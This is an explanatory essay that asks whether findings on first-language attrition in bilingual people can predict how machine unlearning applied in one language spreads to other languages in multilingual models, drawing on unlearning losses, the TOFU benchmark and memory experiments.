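# Does suppressing a behaviour in one language weaken it in others? Bilingual attrition and multilingual language models

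## Language attrition in people and unlearning in multilingual models

Language attrition is the decline of a healthy person's command of a language they once spoke well. It usually happens after someone who grew up with one language (the first language, or L1) settles where people speak another (a second language, or L2). Some years later, they find that L1 words come more slowly. Machine unlearning has a loosely similar outcome. Engineers take a language model that has learned something, such as a private person's details or a harmful stereotype, and train it further so that it stops producing that material but keeps its other abilities. Many such models work in dozens of languages. Engineers usually do this training in only one of them, most often English, and want to know whether the model also stops producing the material in the others.

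Linguists have studied language attrition in people, and machine-learning researchers have studied unlearning in multilingual models, almost separately. Any prediction about one based on findings about the other is therefore an inference, and both terms need defining first.

### What counts as attrition

According to Gallo, Bermudez-Margaretto and colleagues (2021), in *First Language Attrition*, the most widely accepted definition of attrition is a "non-pathological decrease in a language" that the person had already acquired. This excludes language loss caused by dementia or brain injury (aphasia), as well as people who never finished learning the language as children. Children adopted abroad very early who lose all contact with their birth language forget it fast and almost completely, but that may be incomplete learning rather than attrition, so Gallo and colleagues consider only people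 whose decline began after puberty. The definition also excludes someone who speaks Turkish only twice a year but does so as quickly and accurately as ever.

Researchers disagree about whether temporary effects count as attrition. *First Language Attrition and Dominance* (Köpke and Genevska-Hanke, 2018) cites a broad definition that includes any change to the first language caused by disuse, transfer or having two languages active at once. Under that definition, a student who names pictures more slowly in their first language after a few months abroad already shows attrition. *Second language attrition* (Stringer, 2026) still lists the status of such short-lived effects as an open question. The choice of definition matters for any comparison with language models because the broad one includes declines that a few weeks at home might reverse.

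The usual signs of attrition are mild. Schmid and Yılmaz (2018), in *Predictors of Language Dominance*, review studies in which attriters named pictures more slowly and less accurately than monolinguals, and produced fewer words in verbal fluency tasks (such as listing as many animals as they could in a minute). Their spontaneous speech was also slower, with more pauses, repetitions and self-corrections. Attrition can also occur without emigration. In *First Language Lexical Attrition in a First Language Setting*, Chinese-speaking teachers of English who still lived among Chinese speakers took longer than a comparison group to recognise common Chinese words.

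Attriters rarely make outright mistakes. Gallo and colleagues put their error rates at 1 to 5 percent, which is why timed tasks detect attrition that grammar tests miss. Production also seems to suffer before comprehension. *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science* (Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer, 2019) describes people who can no longer produce a word but still recognise it, and treats this kind of forgetting as difficulty accessing the word rather than loss of it. Its evidence mostly concerns foreign languages learned later in life, so applying it to a first language requires an extra inference.

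### Cross-linguistic influence and dominance

Cross-linguistic influence is any effect of one of a speaker's languages on another. A foreign accent is a familiar example of the first language shaping the second, but the second can also shape the first. Schmid and Köpke's *The relevance of first language attrition to theories of bilingual development* describes a multilingual's languages as closely linked and constantly interacting. Gallo and colleagues give the example of Italian speakers immersed in English who came to rate certain relative clauses as less acceptable because English does not permit them, although Italian does. Attrition may result from this kind of influence, from disuse, or from simplification within the first language itself, and these causes are hard to tell apart. For example, Russian speakers living with English shift towards subject-verb-object order when they retell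 stories in Russian. They may be copying English, or drifting towards the order that was already most common in Russian.

Dominance is the advantage of one language over another within a single speaker, but researchers define that advantage differently. Many mean relative proficiency, some mean daily use, and Köpke and Genevska-Hanke mean ease of access, so that the dominant language is the one in which the speaker retrieves words faster, even if they know the other one better. Hamann, Rinke and Genevska-Hanke (2019) call the definition "far from being settled" in an editorial in *Bilingual Language Development*. Researchers often compute dominance as a single number. The formula in *A theoretically driven and empirically grounded calculation for language dominance* weights a speaker's ability in each language by the age at which they acquired it, then subtracts one result from the other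 to give a score between −1 and 1. Schmid and Yılmaz object to difference scores in general, because a person who is excellent in both languages gets the same result as a person who is poor in both. For a model, the dominant language is simply the one with the larger share of the training data, or the one in which the model performs better.

### How one model holds many languages

A language model is a set of numbers, often billions of them, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in a text more probable. It doesn't reserve separate weights for each language, so Turkish and English sentences adjust the same weights, which can help predict both. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, point to these shared weights as the reason nobody can assume in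 advance that removing something in one language will, or won't, affect the others.

Some of what the languages share appears to be meaning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which models that learned a task in one language could do it in others, without any training aimed at that transfer, and more readily between similar languages. It also summarises a rough three-stage picture of how a model's layers, which run one after another, process text. The early layers deal with the words of the input, the middle layers represent its meaning in a form largely common to all languages, and the late layers turn the result into words of a particular language. The common form may lean towards whichever language dominated training, often English.

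### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts from a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. The principled method is to train a model from scratch without the forget set. That takes far too much compute for a large model, so engineers continue training the existing one and hope the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a question, $y$ its correct answer, and $\theta$ the model's weights. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. $\mathbb{E}_F$ is an average over the forget set, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is one over the retain set. Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a quantity that training minimizes.

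**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and this unlearning loss lowers it. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training can keep reducing the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified classifier, examples that have already been forgotten keep changing the weights at a roughly constant rate. In the paper's language-model experiments, general performance fell quickly to zero and the outputs turned to gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

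**Gradient difference** adds a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term is ordinary training on the retain set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this form but divide each log-probability by the length of the answer. Farashah and colleagues also multiply the two terms by adjustable constants.

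**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** comes from a different line of work. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simple way to train a model on human choices between two answers. For unlearning, engineers supply the choices themselves. The preferred answer $y^+$ is a refusal such as "I don't know", and the rejected answer $y^-$ is the true one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

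Here $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before unlearning. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The two fractions measure how much more or less probable each answer is than under the reference model, and the loss falls as the refusal's fraction grows relative to the true answer's. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how soon the gradient shrinks as that gap widens.

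**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, from Zhang and colleagues, drops the preferred answer and keeps only the rejected one, which is now just $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If $r$ is the fraction inside, differentiating shows that each example's gradient is the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. When the reference is the model before unlearning, $r$ starts at 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods begin identically. The multiplier then shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. For a thirty-token answer with $\beta = 0.1$, once every token is half as probable, $r^\beta$ is 1/8 and the multiplier is 2/9. Gradient ascent has no such reduction, and Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that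 the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly with the multiplier. The choice of reference varies between experiments. Xiang and colleagues use the model from before it learned the facts, so $r$ starts above 1 and the first update is stronger.

Engineers often add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model's predictions on the retain set. Training this way does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The forget terms in all four losses depend only on output probabilities, which a model can lower by erasure, where the stored information disappears, or by suppression, where it remains but something blocks its expression. DPO directly rewards refusals, so a model can satisfy it especially easily through suppression.

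### The TOFU benchmark

To test any of this, researchers need to know exactly what a model learned and where from, which they rarely do with real facts. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all, covering birthplace, parents' occupations, genre, prizes and books. A first attempt with a loose prompt produced authors who were too similar, mostly born between 1970 and 1980 and often with "echoes" or "whispers" in their book titles, so the team specified each author's main attributes in advance.

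A model first learns all 200 authors through fine-tuning, which is additional training on a small dataset. It then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent) and keep the rest. Two further question sets, on real authors and on general world facts, measure how much the unlearning damages other knowledge. To test the forgetting, Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forget set, and check whether a statistical test can distinguish them by how strongly they favour true answers over false ones. Producing the comparison model takes little compute, because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without a few of the authors.

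Using invented facts matters even more with several languages, because a real fact such as the name of Turkey's capital appears in training text in nearly all of them. If engineers removed that fact in English and the model still gave it in Turkish, they could not tell whether the removal had failed to spread or the model had learned the fact separately from Turkish text. With an invented author, the experimenter chooses the learning language (in which the model learns the fact), the unlearning language (in which the fact is removed) and the query language (in which the model is questioned afterwards). The removal has spread if the model recalls the fact less well in any language other than the unlearning language. Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into four languages besides English, and Farashah and colleagues into nine. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues built a similar benchmark, FAME,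 with 1,000 invented actors and questions in five European languages.

This control limits how far the results apply. TOFU tests the removal of everything about a person, and Maini and colleagues deliberately leave out what they call behaviour-level unlearning, such as making a model drop a bad habit. The model also learns the facts only during fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from the original training may respond differently to unlearning.

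### A fact taught in Turkish and removed in English

One of the invented authors is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956 and known for French literature. In one of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the model Qwen2.5-7B learns about him and the other 199 authors in Turkish only. Asked in Turkish about authors it will later have to forget, it scores 99 out of 100. (A second model does the marking, by judging whether each answer and the reference answer imply one another.)

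The next step uses DPO in English, with no Turkish data, to remove the two authors in the forget set, who account for 40 questions. For example, an English question about Al-Kuwaiti's genre is paired with two English answers, a refusal as $y^+$ and the true answer as $y^-$. For each such example, training also draws ten from the retain set to preserve the model's answers about the other authors.

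Finally, the experimenters ask about the forgotten authors in Turkish again. The score has fallen by 55 points, to about 44, plus or minus 8 points across five different forget sets. Removal in Turkish lowers the score by 95 points, so the English training did more than half as much damage. Yet the model could hardly answer the questions in English even before the removal, when it scored 11.

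## The argument from bilinguals to models, stated premise by premise

Removing two invented authors in English cost the model more than half its score on them in Turkish. Removals often reach other languages much less than that. Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning stayed mostly within the language in which they applied it, and *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes the pattern across earlier experiments as "often incomplete, uneven, and asymmetric". Research on bilinguals looks like a promising way to predict which languages a removal will reach, since linguists already use dominance and relatedness to explain how one language affects another. The argument for borrowing their predictions goes like this:

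1. In bilinguals, a change in one language affects the other, and the effect depends on which language is dominant and how closely the two are related.
2. This happens because the languages share storage and compete for retrieval.
3. Multilingual models also share storage across languages.
4. Suppressing something in a model acts on the shared part, as the human process does.

If all four premises hold, then when engineers remove a behaviour in one language, dominance and relatedness should predict which other languages lose it. This argument is a reconstruction, and no attrition researcher appears to defend it in this form.

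### Where the premises are weak

The evidence for an effect of relatedness is patchier than the first premise suggests. Gallo and colleagues describe a comparison of Portuguese speakers who had switched to either Dutch or French. The study found very little interference from either language, even though French is much closer to Portuguese and so might have interfered more.

Disuse is a rival explanation for the second premise. If a first language fades because its speaker has stopped using it, we can't infer anything about shared storage from the fading. Gallo and colleagues find mixed evidence for both accounts. A model has no counterpart to disuse because its weights change only during training. If nobody questions a model in Turkish for a year, it will answer Turkish questions just as well afterwards. Any part of human attrition that comes from disuse therefore can't carry over to models.

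The claim that models share storage across languages is the safest of the four, but the degree of sharing varies. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues that forgetting may transfer if the same fact is stored in overlapping parts of the weights in different languages, and that imperfect overlap can leave traces of the fact in the other languages.

Most of the argument's problems are in the fourth premise. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed a model's late layers and left the shared middle ones largely intact, so "the shared part" may not be where the facts are. A shared effect is still possible, because the late layers could contain a general "refuse to answer" signal that works in every language.

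The other difficulty is on the human side. "Table" and "mesa" share a concept, and when a speaker wants to name the object, that concept acts as a cue that brings the two words into competition. In *Inhibiting Your Native Language*, Levy, McVeigh and colleagues (2007) had English speakers repeatedly name objects in Spanish. The English words became harder to retrieve, and the team traced this to inhibition of the words' sounds, though Mickan and colleagues note that a later attempt to replicate the result failed. The speakers were using the concept itself throughout. On this account, inhibition weakens something the two words don't share, whereas the fourth premise requires it to weaken something they do. The argument therefore uses "share" in two different ways.

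### Two readings of "table" and "mesa"

Suppose an English speaker settles in Madrid. Every time she sees a table, both "table" and "mesa" become active, and she says "mesa". Under the Activation Threshold Hypothesis, which Mickan and colleagues discuss, each word has a threshold that its activation must exceed before the speaker can retrieve it. Saying "mesa" lowers its threshold. The threshold for "table" rises, both because she inhibits it as a competitor and because she doesn't use it. After some years, she retrieves "table" slowly. This is the **competition reading**, in which using language B weakens language A.

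Its counterpart in a model is further training in B. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model on a random mix of English and French passages, then continued training it on English alone. The model's rate of producing French dropped sharply in fewer than 100 training steps, well before its internal representations of French deteriorated. The training did not penalize French. A similar experiment with English and Turkish gave a similar result, so the drop doesn't seem to require two closely related languages.

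In the **spread reading**, weakening an item in language A also weakens its equivalent in language B, so both "mesa" and "table" become harder for the speaker to retrieve. The counterpart in language models is unlearning, in which engineers suppress a fact in Spanish and then ask about it in English.

Attrition research is mostly about competition between languages, but the practical question about models is mostly whether suppression in one language spreads to others. Emigrants don't set out to lose particular words, so we learn little from observing them about what happens to a word's equivalents when someone deliberately suppresses it. A memory study, *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, comes closer. Participants learned word pairs such as BEACH and AFRICA. Later, on seeing the first word, they had to keep the second out of mind, either by blocking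 it or by thinking of something else. Both groups afterwards recalled the suppressed words less often than words they had learned but not practised or suppressed. The list of suppressed words is much more like a forget set than the words emigrants lose are. But this wasn't a study of bilinguals, and nobody appears to have published a version in which people suppress a word in one language and then try to recall its equivalent in another.

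The one human result that bears on forgetting across languages counts against the spread reading. Recalling some items usually makes related, unrecalled items harder to remember. Vlasceanu and Coman (2019), in *Language Impacts Memory*, report that this effect disappeared in Romanian-English bilinguals who studied the material and took the test in Romanian but practised in English. Any suppression during the English practice didn't reach Romanian. This is thin evidence from a conference poster, and participants weren't trying to forget, since this kind of forgetting is a side effect of practice.

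### What each reading predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from findings about people, and from some simple facts about training, to cases that the attrition literature doesn't cover.

| | Competition reading | Spread reading |
|---|---|---|
| Practising "mesa" | Weakens "table" | No clear prediction |
| Suppressing "mesa" | Leaves "table" alone or helps it | Weakens "table" |
| Language with more to lose | The dominant one | The weaker one |
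| Similar word forms | Protect the other language | Expose the other language |

The disagreement about suppression follows from what competition means. If two words compete, weakening one should help the other. The training formulas give the same result in a simple case. Take a position in a text where either word could come next, such as the start of a caption in a bilingual furniture catalogue, and assume that each word is a single token. The model gives every token a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p$ that sum to 1. Ordinary training on "mesa" minimizes $-\log p_{mesa}$, and

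$$\frac{\partial\left(-\log p_{mesa}\right)}{\partial z_{table}} = p_{table}$$

If training adjusted the scores directly, with step size $\eta$, each step would lower the score of "table" by $\eta\, p_{table}$. Gradient ascent on "mesa" reverses the sign, so it would raise the score of "table" by the same amount. So if competition were the only effect, unlearning a word in one language would make its equivalent more likely.

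Training doesn't adjust the scores directly, though. It adjusts weights that process both languages, so a change that disrupts the general representation of tables can lower both words' scores at once. This is the spread reading. A real model is subject to both this effect and direct competition between the words, but the competition is probably weak in most text. After an English opening, "mesa" already has almost no probability, so training can hardly lower it further. A human bilingual, by contrast, has both words active even while speaking only one of the languages.

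The same formula predicts that training in the weaker language suppresses the dominant one more than the reverse. If the model assigns "table" a probability of 0.6 at that position and "mesa" 0.1, a training step on "mesa" lowers the score of "table" by $0.6\eta$, six times the $0.1\eta$ by which a step on "table" lowers the score of "mesa". The human equivalent would be that speakers have to inhibit a strong competitor more than a weak one. In real attrition, the amount each language is used may outweigh this difference, and after enough years abroad the second language may itself become dominant.

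The direction of spread depends on how each word is linked to its meaning. *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation* had English-Spanish bilinguals name pictures and then translate words, some of which referred to things they had just named. Naming the pictures affected later translation from the first language into the second, but not in the other direction. The paper concludes that people translate into their second language by way of meaning, and back into their first through direct links between words. Suppose a learner also understands "mesa" by first thinking of "table". Losing "table" would then cut "mesa" off from its meaning, but losing "mesa" would not affect "table". Spread should therefore run from the dominant language to the weaker one, and become more equal in the two directions as the learner starts to connect "mesa" with tables directly.

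A model whose middle layers lean towards English might behave like this learner. A Spanish question would reach the stored fact through something close to an English representation, so removing the fact in English would affect Spanish more than removing it in Spanish would affect English. If the shared representation doesn't favour any language, damage to it should affect both languages about equally, whichever one the engineers used.

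On the spread reading, relatedness between languages also has opposite effects in bilinguals and models. The Spanish word "mesa" looks nothing like the English "table", but the Portuguese word is also "mesa", so a Spanish speaker who moves to Lisbon keeps practising something very close to her own word. Mickan and colleagues argue that speakers don't need to suppress a word that shares its form with the one they want, and note that studies have often found less attrition in cognates. They leave open what happens when the forms overlap only partly. In a model, the shared form would put the Portuguese word at risk, because unlearning "mesa" in Spanish trains the model on the same string of letters that it would need in Portuguese.

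Invented authors are a similar case. A name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti can keep its spelling in English, German and Turkish, but Russian and Chinese write it in other scripts. So the spread reading predicts larger losses among languages that share a script, even if their grammars are very different. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) remarks that forgetting often transfers between closely related languages and can weaken across scripts, which is at least consistent with this prediction.

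A single unlearning run can involve both spread and competition, because training on the retain set is practice in the unlearning language. In the Turkish example, the English training also included questions about authors the model was meant to remember. If practising those facts in English weakened them in Turkish, Turkish scores on those authors should have fallen. Xiang and colleagues report only very small changes on the retain set, with no consistent pattern. So the 55-point fall for the forgotten authors looks like spread, and competition can't explain much of it.

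### Whether anyone has tested the comparison

No published study appears to have tested predictions from attrition research on unlearning. The closest is *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether dominance and relatedness affect models the way they affect bilingual people.

Issam and colleagues trained small models on one of 15 first languages, from German to Japanese, with English as the second. Each model trained for 64,000 steps, with English introduced at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. The later English was introduced, the more dominant the first language was. The researchers tested the models on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured harmful influence from the first language by counting the pairs that a model trained only on English got right and the bilingual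 model got wrong. The rank correlation between this influence and the first language's grammatical distance from English was 0.37 in size, and not statistically significant, when both languages were present from the start. It was 0.74 when English came last. Showing a model a sentence in one language affected its judgments in the other less when that other language was dominant.

This is decent evidence that the first premise has a counterpart in models, but much weaker evidence about unlearning. The main experiments measured how a first language affects a second, whereas attrition is the effect of a second language on the first. Issam and colleagues also kept training on the first language to stop the models from forgetting it. Starting English later left less time to train on it, so greater dominance of the first language always came with poorer English.

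In other experiments, the first language does decline. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025), models became much worse at predicting first-language text as soon as training switched entirely to the second. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found that long training in a first language did not protect it, as growing up with a language seems to do in people. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), speech models with more first-language training tended to lose more of it. All of these test the competition reading, since only training on the second language weakens the first. None of them suppresses an item in one language and then tests its equivalent in another.

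A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a model trained to recall a set of invented facts in both Spanish and English, train one copy further on those facts in Spanish, and make another copy unlearn them in Spanish. They would then test both copies on the facts in English, and repeat the experiment with language pairs that differ in dominance and relatedness.

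## Competition between languages and the forgetting of words

According to the competition account, practising "mesa" makes "table" harder to retrieve. This is hard to test in emigrants because researchers can't control which words they practise and which they neglect. Several teams have instead tried to produce the forgetting in a laboratory, within hours or days, using methods that memory researchers developed for word lists.

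### Retrieval-induced forgetting

Most of these experiments adapt a procedure that Anderson, Bjork and Bjork published in 1994. Participants first study pairs made up of a category and one of its members, such as FRUIT–banana, FRUIT–apple and ANIMAL–cat. They then practise recalling half the members of half the categories. For example, they might see the prompt FRUIT–ba___ several times, but never a prompt for "apple" or for any animal. After about 20 minutes of unrelated tasks, they try to recall the whole list. They recall practised words like "banana" best. But they recall words like "apple" less often than words like "cat", although they studied both equally and practised neither, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting.

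Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, repeated the procedure with 72 students and then with a more varied sample from the internet, and found the forgetting both times. But they also list studies in which small changes removed the effect. Other researchers did not find it when they waited 24 hours before the final test, told participants to link the items together while studying, or used very similar competing items. Sometimes the effect reverses. In one experiment, people who practised answering questions about a passage on toucans later did better on related questions they had not practised.

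For bilinguals, the concept takes the place of the category, so naming a picture of an apple in Spanish might make the English word harder to recall. But the analogy is weak, because a word and its translation have almost the same meaning, and the forgetting tends to disappear when items are very similar.

Experiments on moment-to-moment naming also show both help and interference between languages. Mickan (2021), in *What was that Spanish word again?*, describes studies in which people named pictures in their second language while ignoring another word. Dutch speakers were slower to say "mountain" when the other word was "bench", which sounds like "berg", the Dutch word for mountain. Apparently, "berg" was active and interfering. But people name the picture faster when the word to ignore is the translation of its name. According to *Crosslinguistic influence in the bilingual lexicon*, researchers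 have largely ignored this conflict, partly because the evidence for help and for harm often comes from separate literatures.

### Does naming in Spanish weaken English?

In *Inhibiting Your Native Language*, Levy and colleagues studied English speakers who were still learning Spanish. After the participants repeatedly named pictures in Spanish, the team tested their English with rhymes. To test "snake", for instance, one might ask for a word that rhymes with "break".

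The test uses rhymes because a picture would leave the result open to two explanations. Someone who sees the snake again may be slow to say "snake" because "serpiente" comes to mind first, even if their memory of the English word is as good as ever. A rhyme has no link to the Spanish word, so if people still can't produce "snake", the English word itself has presumably become harder to reach. This is what Levy and colleagues found. When they tested access to the concepts, however, naming in Spanish had helped, so they traced the forgetting to the word's sound. Participants whose English was much more fluent than their Spanish showed more inhibition, which fits the idea that beginners have to hold back a much stronger native word.

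Runnqvist and Costa (2012), in *Is retrieval-induced forgetting behind the bilingual disadvantage in speech production?*, tested how reliable this was. They showed participants drawings labelled in their weaker language, and had them name three-quarters of the drawings in either that language or their first. Then they used rhymes to test recall of all the first-language words. Participants recalled more first-language words for drawings they had named in the weaker language than for drawings they hadn't named. Runnqvist and Costa concluded that speaking a second language protects the first.

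Low statistical power is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because a replication that is too small usually finds no effect rather than the opposite one. The test wasn't easier either, since both teams used rhymes, and Mickan calls the two set-ups almost identical. Runnqvist and Costa also tested various groups of speakers. Fluency might explain some of the difference. If Runnqvist and Costa's participants were more balanced bilinguals, Levy and colleagues would expect less inhibition, but not a benefit.

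Naming a snake in Spanish may have two effects at once, which would reconcile the results. It may make the concept easier to reach, which would help every word for it, and also inhibit the sound of the English word. Which effect is stronger would then depend on the speaker. But an account with two opposing effects of unknown size can fit almost any result, so it is weak until it makes a prediction of its own. For now, Levy and colleagues' finding is weak support for the claim that practising a second language makes people forget words in their first. They also tested English immediately after the Spanish practice, so even if the effect is real, it may not last.

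Costa and Runnqvist later found harm themselves, with a different test. In *Error-based learning and lexical competition in word production*, Runnqvist, Strijkers and Costa had people name pictures or words in one language, then name the same pictures, mixed with new ones, in another. People named the old pictures more slowly than the new ones. The researchers were testing whether word retrieval involves error-based learning, in which naming something strengthens the chosen word and weakens each rival according to how active it wrongly was. Training a language model on "mesa" lowers the score of "table" by a similar rule.

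### Forgetting a newly learned language

The evidence is better for languages that people have just learned. In *Retroactive interference from translation equivalents*, Isurin and McDonald (2001) presented participants with a list of Russian words 10 times and then a list of Hebrew words 2, 5, 10 or 15 times. Both languages were foreign to the participants. For some, the Hebrew words were translations of the Russian ones, and for others they stood for new concepts. Participants forgot more Russian if they had learned translations, and also if they had seen the Hebrew list more often.

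Everyone learned some Hebrew, so the extra forgetting among people who learned translations must come from the shared meanings. In her earlier dissertation, *Mechanisms of First Language Forgetting*, Isurin (1999) had found that overlap in meaning mattered most after many trials with the second list. These experiments were meant to simulate emigration, but they were very different from it. The participants were English monolinguals who learned both languages from scratch, one straight after the other, and took the final test immediately.

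Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2020), in *Between-language competition as a driving force in foreign language attrition*, designed a more realistic version. They taught 40 Spanish words to Dutch speakers who also knew English, after a pre-test to exclude any word that a participant could already name or recognise. The next day, participants saw pictures for half of the words. They named each picture several times in another language, English for some and Dutch for the rest, and judged whether that name contained a particular letter. This took about 15 minutes. After 20 minutes of non-verbal tasks, they named all 40 pictures in Spanish, then named them again about a week later.

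| 43 participants | Words used in Dutch or English | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds wrong, after 20 minutes | 10% | 4% |
| Sounds wrong, after a week | 14% | 10% |
| Slowdown since learning, after 20 minutes | 574 ms | 120 ms |
| Slowdown since learning, after a week | 872 ms | 615 ms |

The slowdown figures cover only words participants named correctly. Participants hadn't used Spanish in between for either half of the list, so disuse can't explain the gap between the columns. After a week, the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in speed still was. A second experiment with 47 new participants, all of whom practised in Dutch, gave much the same result after 20 minutes (7 percent of sounds were wrong compared with 3 percent, and the slowdown was 732 milliseconds compared with 210).

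The one-week result is less certain than the 20-minute effect. Whether retrieval-induced forgetting lasts is an old question, which Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) raise because the benefits of practising retrieval clearly do last. Mickan and her co-authors had already tested every word on the second day, which gave participants extra practice on the words they recalled. The second experiment had no one-week test. Among the participants who practised in English, who had shown the larger effect on the second day, the difference after a week was not statistically significant.

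Other experiments also found slower recall. In *Retrieval Induced Forgetting and Adult Second Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, people who had just learned Welsh words were slower to recall the ones they had since retrieved in English. Mickan, McQueen and colleagues found the same in *Electrophysiological evidence for cross-language interference in foreign-language attrition*, with 27 Dutch speakers and 70 Italian words. Their participants also tended to make more errors on the words they had named in English.

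Participants had learned all of these words at most a day or so earlier. *New in, old out* (Mickan, Slesareva and colleagues, 2024) tested whether words known for years are safer, by teaching Dutch speakers the Spanish for half of a set of English words they already knew. In the first experiment, 31 people became slower to recall those English words, but no less accurate. In the second, 86 people became both slower and less accurate. Words in a well-established foreign language can therefore also become harder to recall. For a native language, the laboratory evidence is still mainly the conflicting results of Levy and colleagues and of Runnqvist and Costa, plus some findings of slower naming.

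### Activation thresholds and disuse

The neurolinguist Michel Paradis proposed the activation threshold hypothesis, under which disuse and inhibition both raise the threshold for retrieving a word. The threshold may eventually become so high that the speaker can't retrieve the word until they encounter or relearn it. The hypothesis also suggests why comprehension outlasts production. Hearing "table" provides activation from outside, whereas a speaker searching for the word has to generate all of it themselves.

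A weakness of the hypothesis is that it fits forgetting caused by either competition or disuse. If an emigrant loses a word, her threshold for it may have risen because she used its translation or because she never used the word, and usually both have happened. Mickan notes that attrition researchers often invoked the hypothesis but had not tested it directly. Her experiments hold disuse constant to isolate the effect of competition, and show that this effect can be large over a day.

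It's less clear how much competition contributes outside the laboratory. Earlier studies of people who were losing a foreign language had failed to link their forgetting to the use of other languages. Mickan, McQueen and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in foreign language attrition*, followed German students through a stay in Spain and their first six months back home, asking them every month what percentage of the time they used each language. How much and how well the students used Spanish predicted how much of it they forgot. This could reflect either disuse of Spanish or competition from other languages, because the percentages add up to 100 and a student who reports less Spanish must also report more of other languages.

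Competition between languages can't explain all attrition. *Is first language attrition possible without second language knowledge?* compares Russian speakers who emigrated to Israel and learned Hebrew with others who didn't. Both groups showed attrition in forming the Russian future tense and in knowing which Russian words go together. The group without Hebrew did worse on the future tense, and since they had no Hebrew to compete with their Russian, something else must have caused their decline.

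### Inhibition or plain interference

Researchers also disagree about what competition does to the losing word. On the inhibition account, practising "banana" weakens "apple" itself. On the interference account, "apple" stays as strong as before, but FRUIT now brings "banana" to mind so reliably that people rarely recall "apple".

A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let $s_{apple}$ and $s_{banana}$ be the strengths of the links from FRUIT to each word, and suppose that the chance of thinking of "apple" is its share of the total:

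$$P(apple \mid FRUIT) = \frac{s_{apple}}{s_{apple} + s_{banana}}$$

If both strengths start at 1, the chance of "apple" is 1/2. If practice raises $s_{banana}$ to 3, that chance drops to 1/4, although the strength of "apple" hasn't changed. In a language model, too, raising one token's score lowers the probabilities of the others, even if their scores stay the same. Inhibition would instead lower the strength of "apple" under every cue.

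A cue unrelated to the practice, such as ORCHARD, can help distinguish interference from inhibition. If interference causes the forgetting, people should recall "apple" as well as ever from this cue, whereas inhibition should make it harder to recall. Rowland and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found no forgetting. In support of inhibition, Wimber et al. (2009) point out that the forgetting also appears in recognition tests, where participants see the word itself and don't need to search for it, so a stronger rival should matter less. But Rowland and colleagues cite other teams that failed to find it in recognition tests, and say the results of different kinds of test are hard to reconcile with any single theory.

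They also describe a third account, based on context. On this account, seeing FRUIT in the final test reminds people of the practice session, where "apple" never appeared, whereas seeing ANIMAL reminds them of the original list. The same thing could happen to a Dutch speaker who sees a picture she has just spent 15 minutes naming in English.

In the Italian experiment, Mickan and her co-authors measured a brain response called the N2, which peaks between 200 and 350 milliseconds after a picture appears and which researchers associate with interference. While participants named pictures in English, the N2 was larger for words they were later slow to recall in Italian. This suggests that the forgetting begins during the practice, as inhibition would predict, and not only at the final test. However, some researchers think the N2 reflects a conflict between responses, not the inhibition that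 resolves it. The Welsh study didn't find the brain signals that it was designed to detect.

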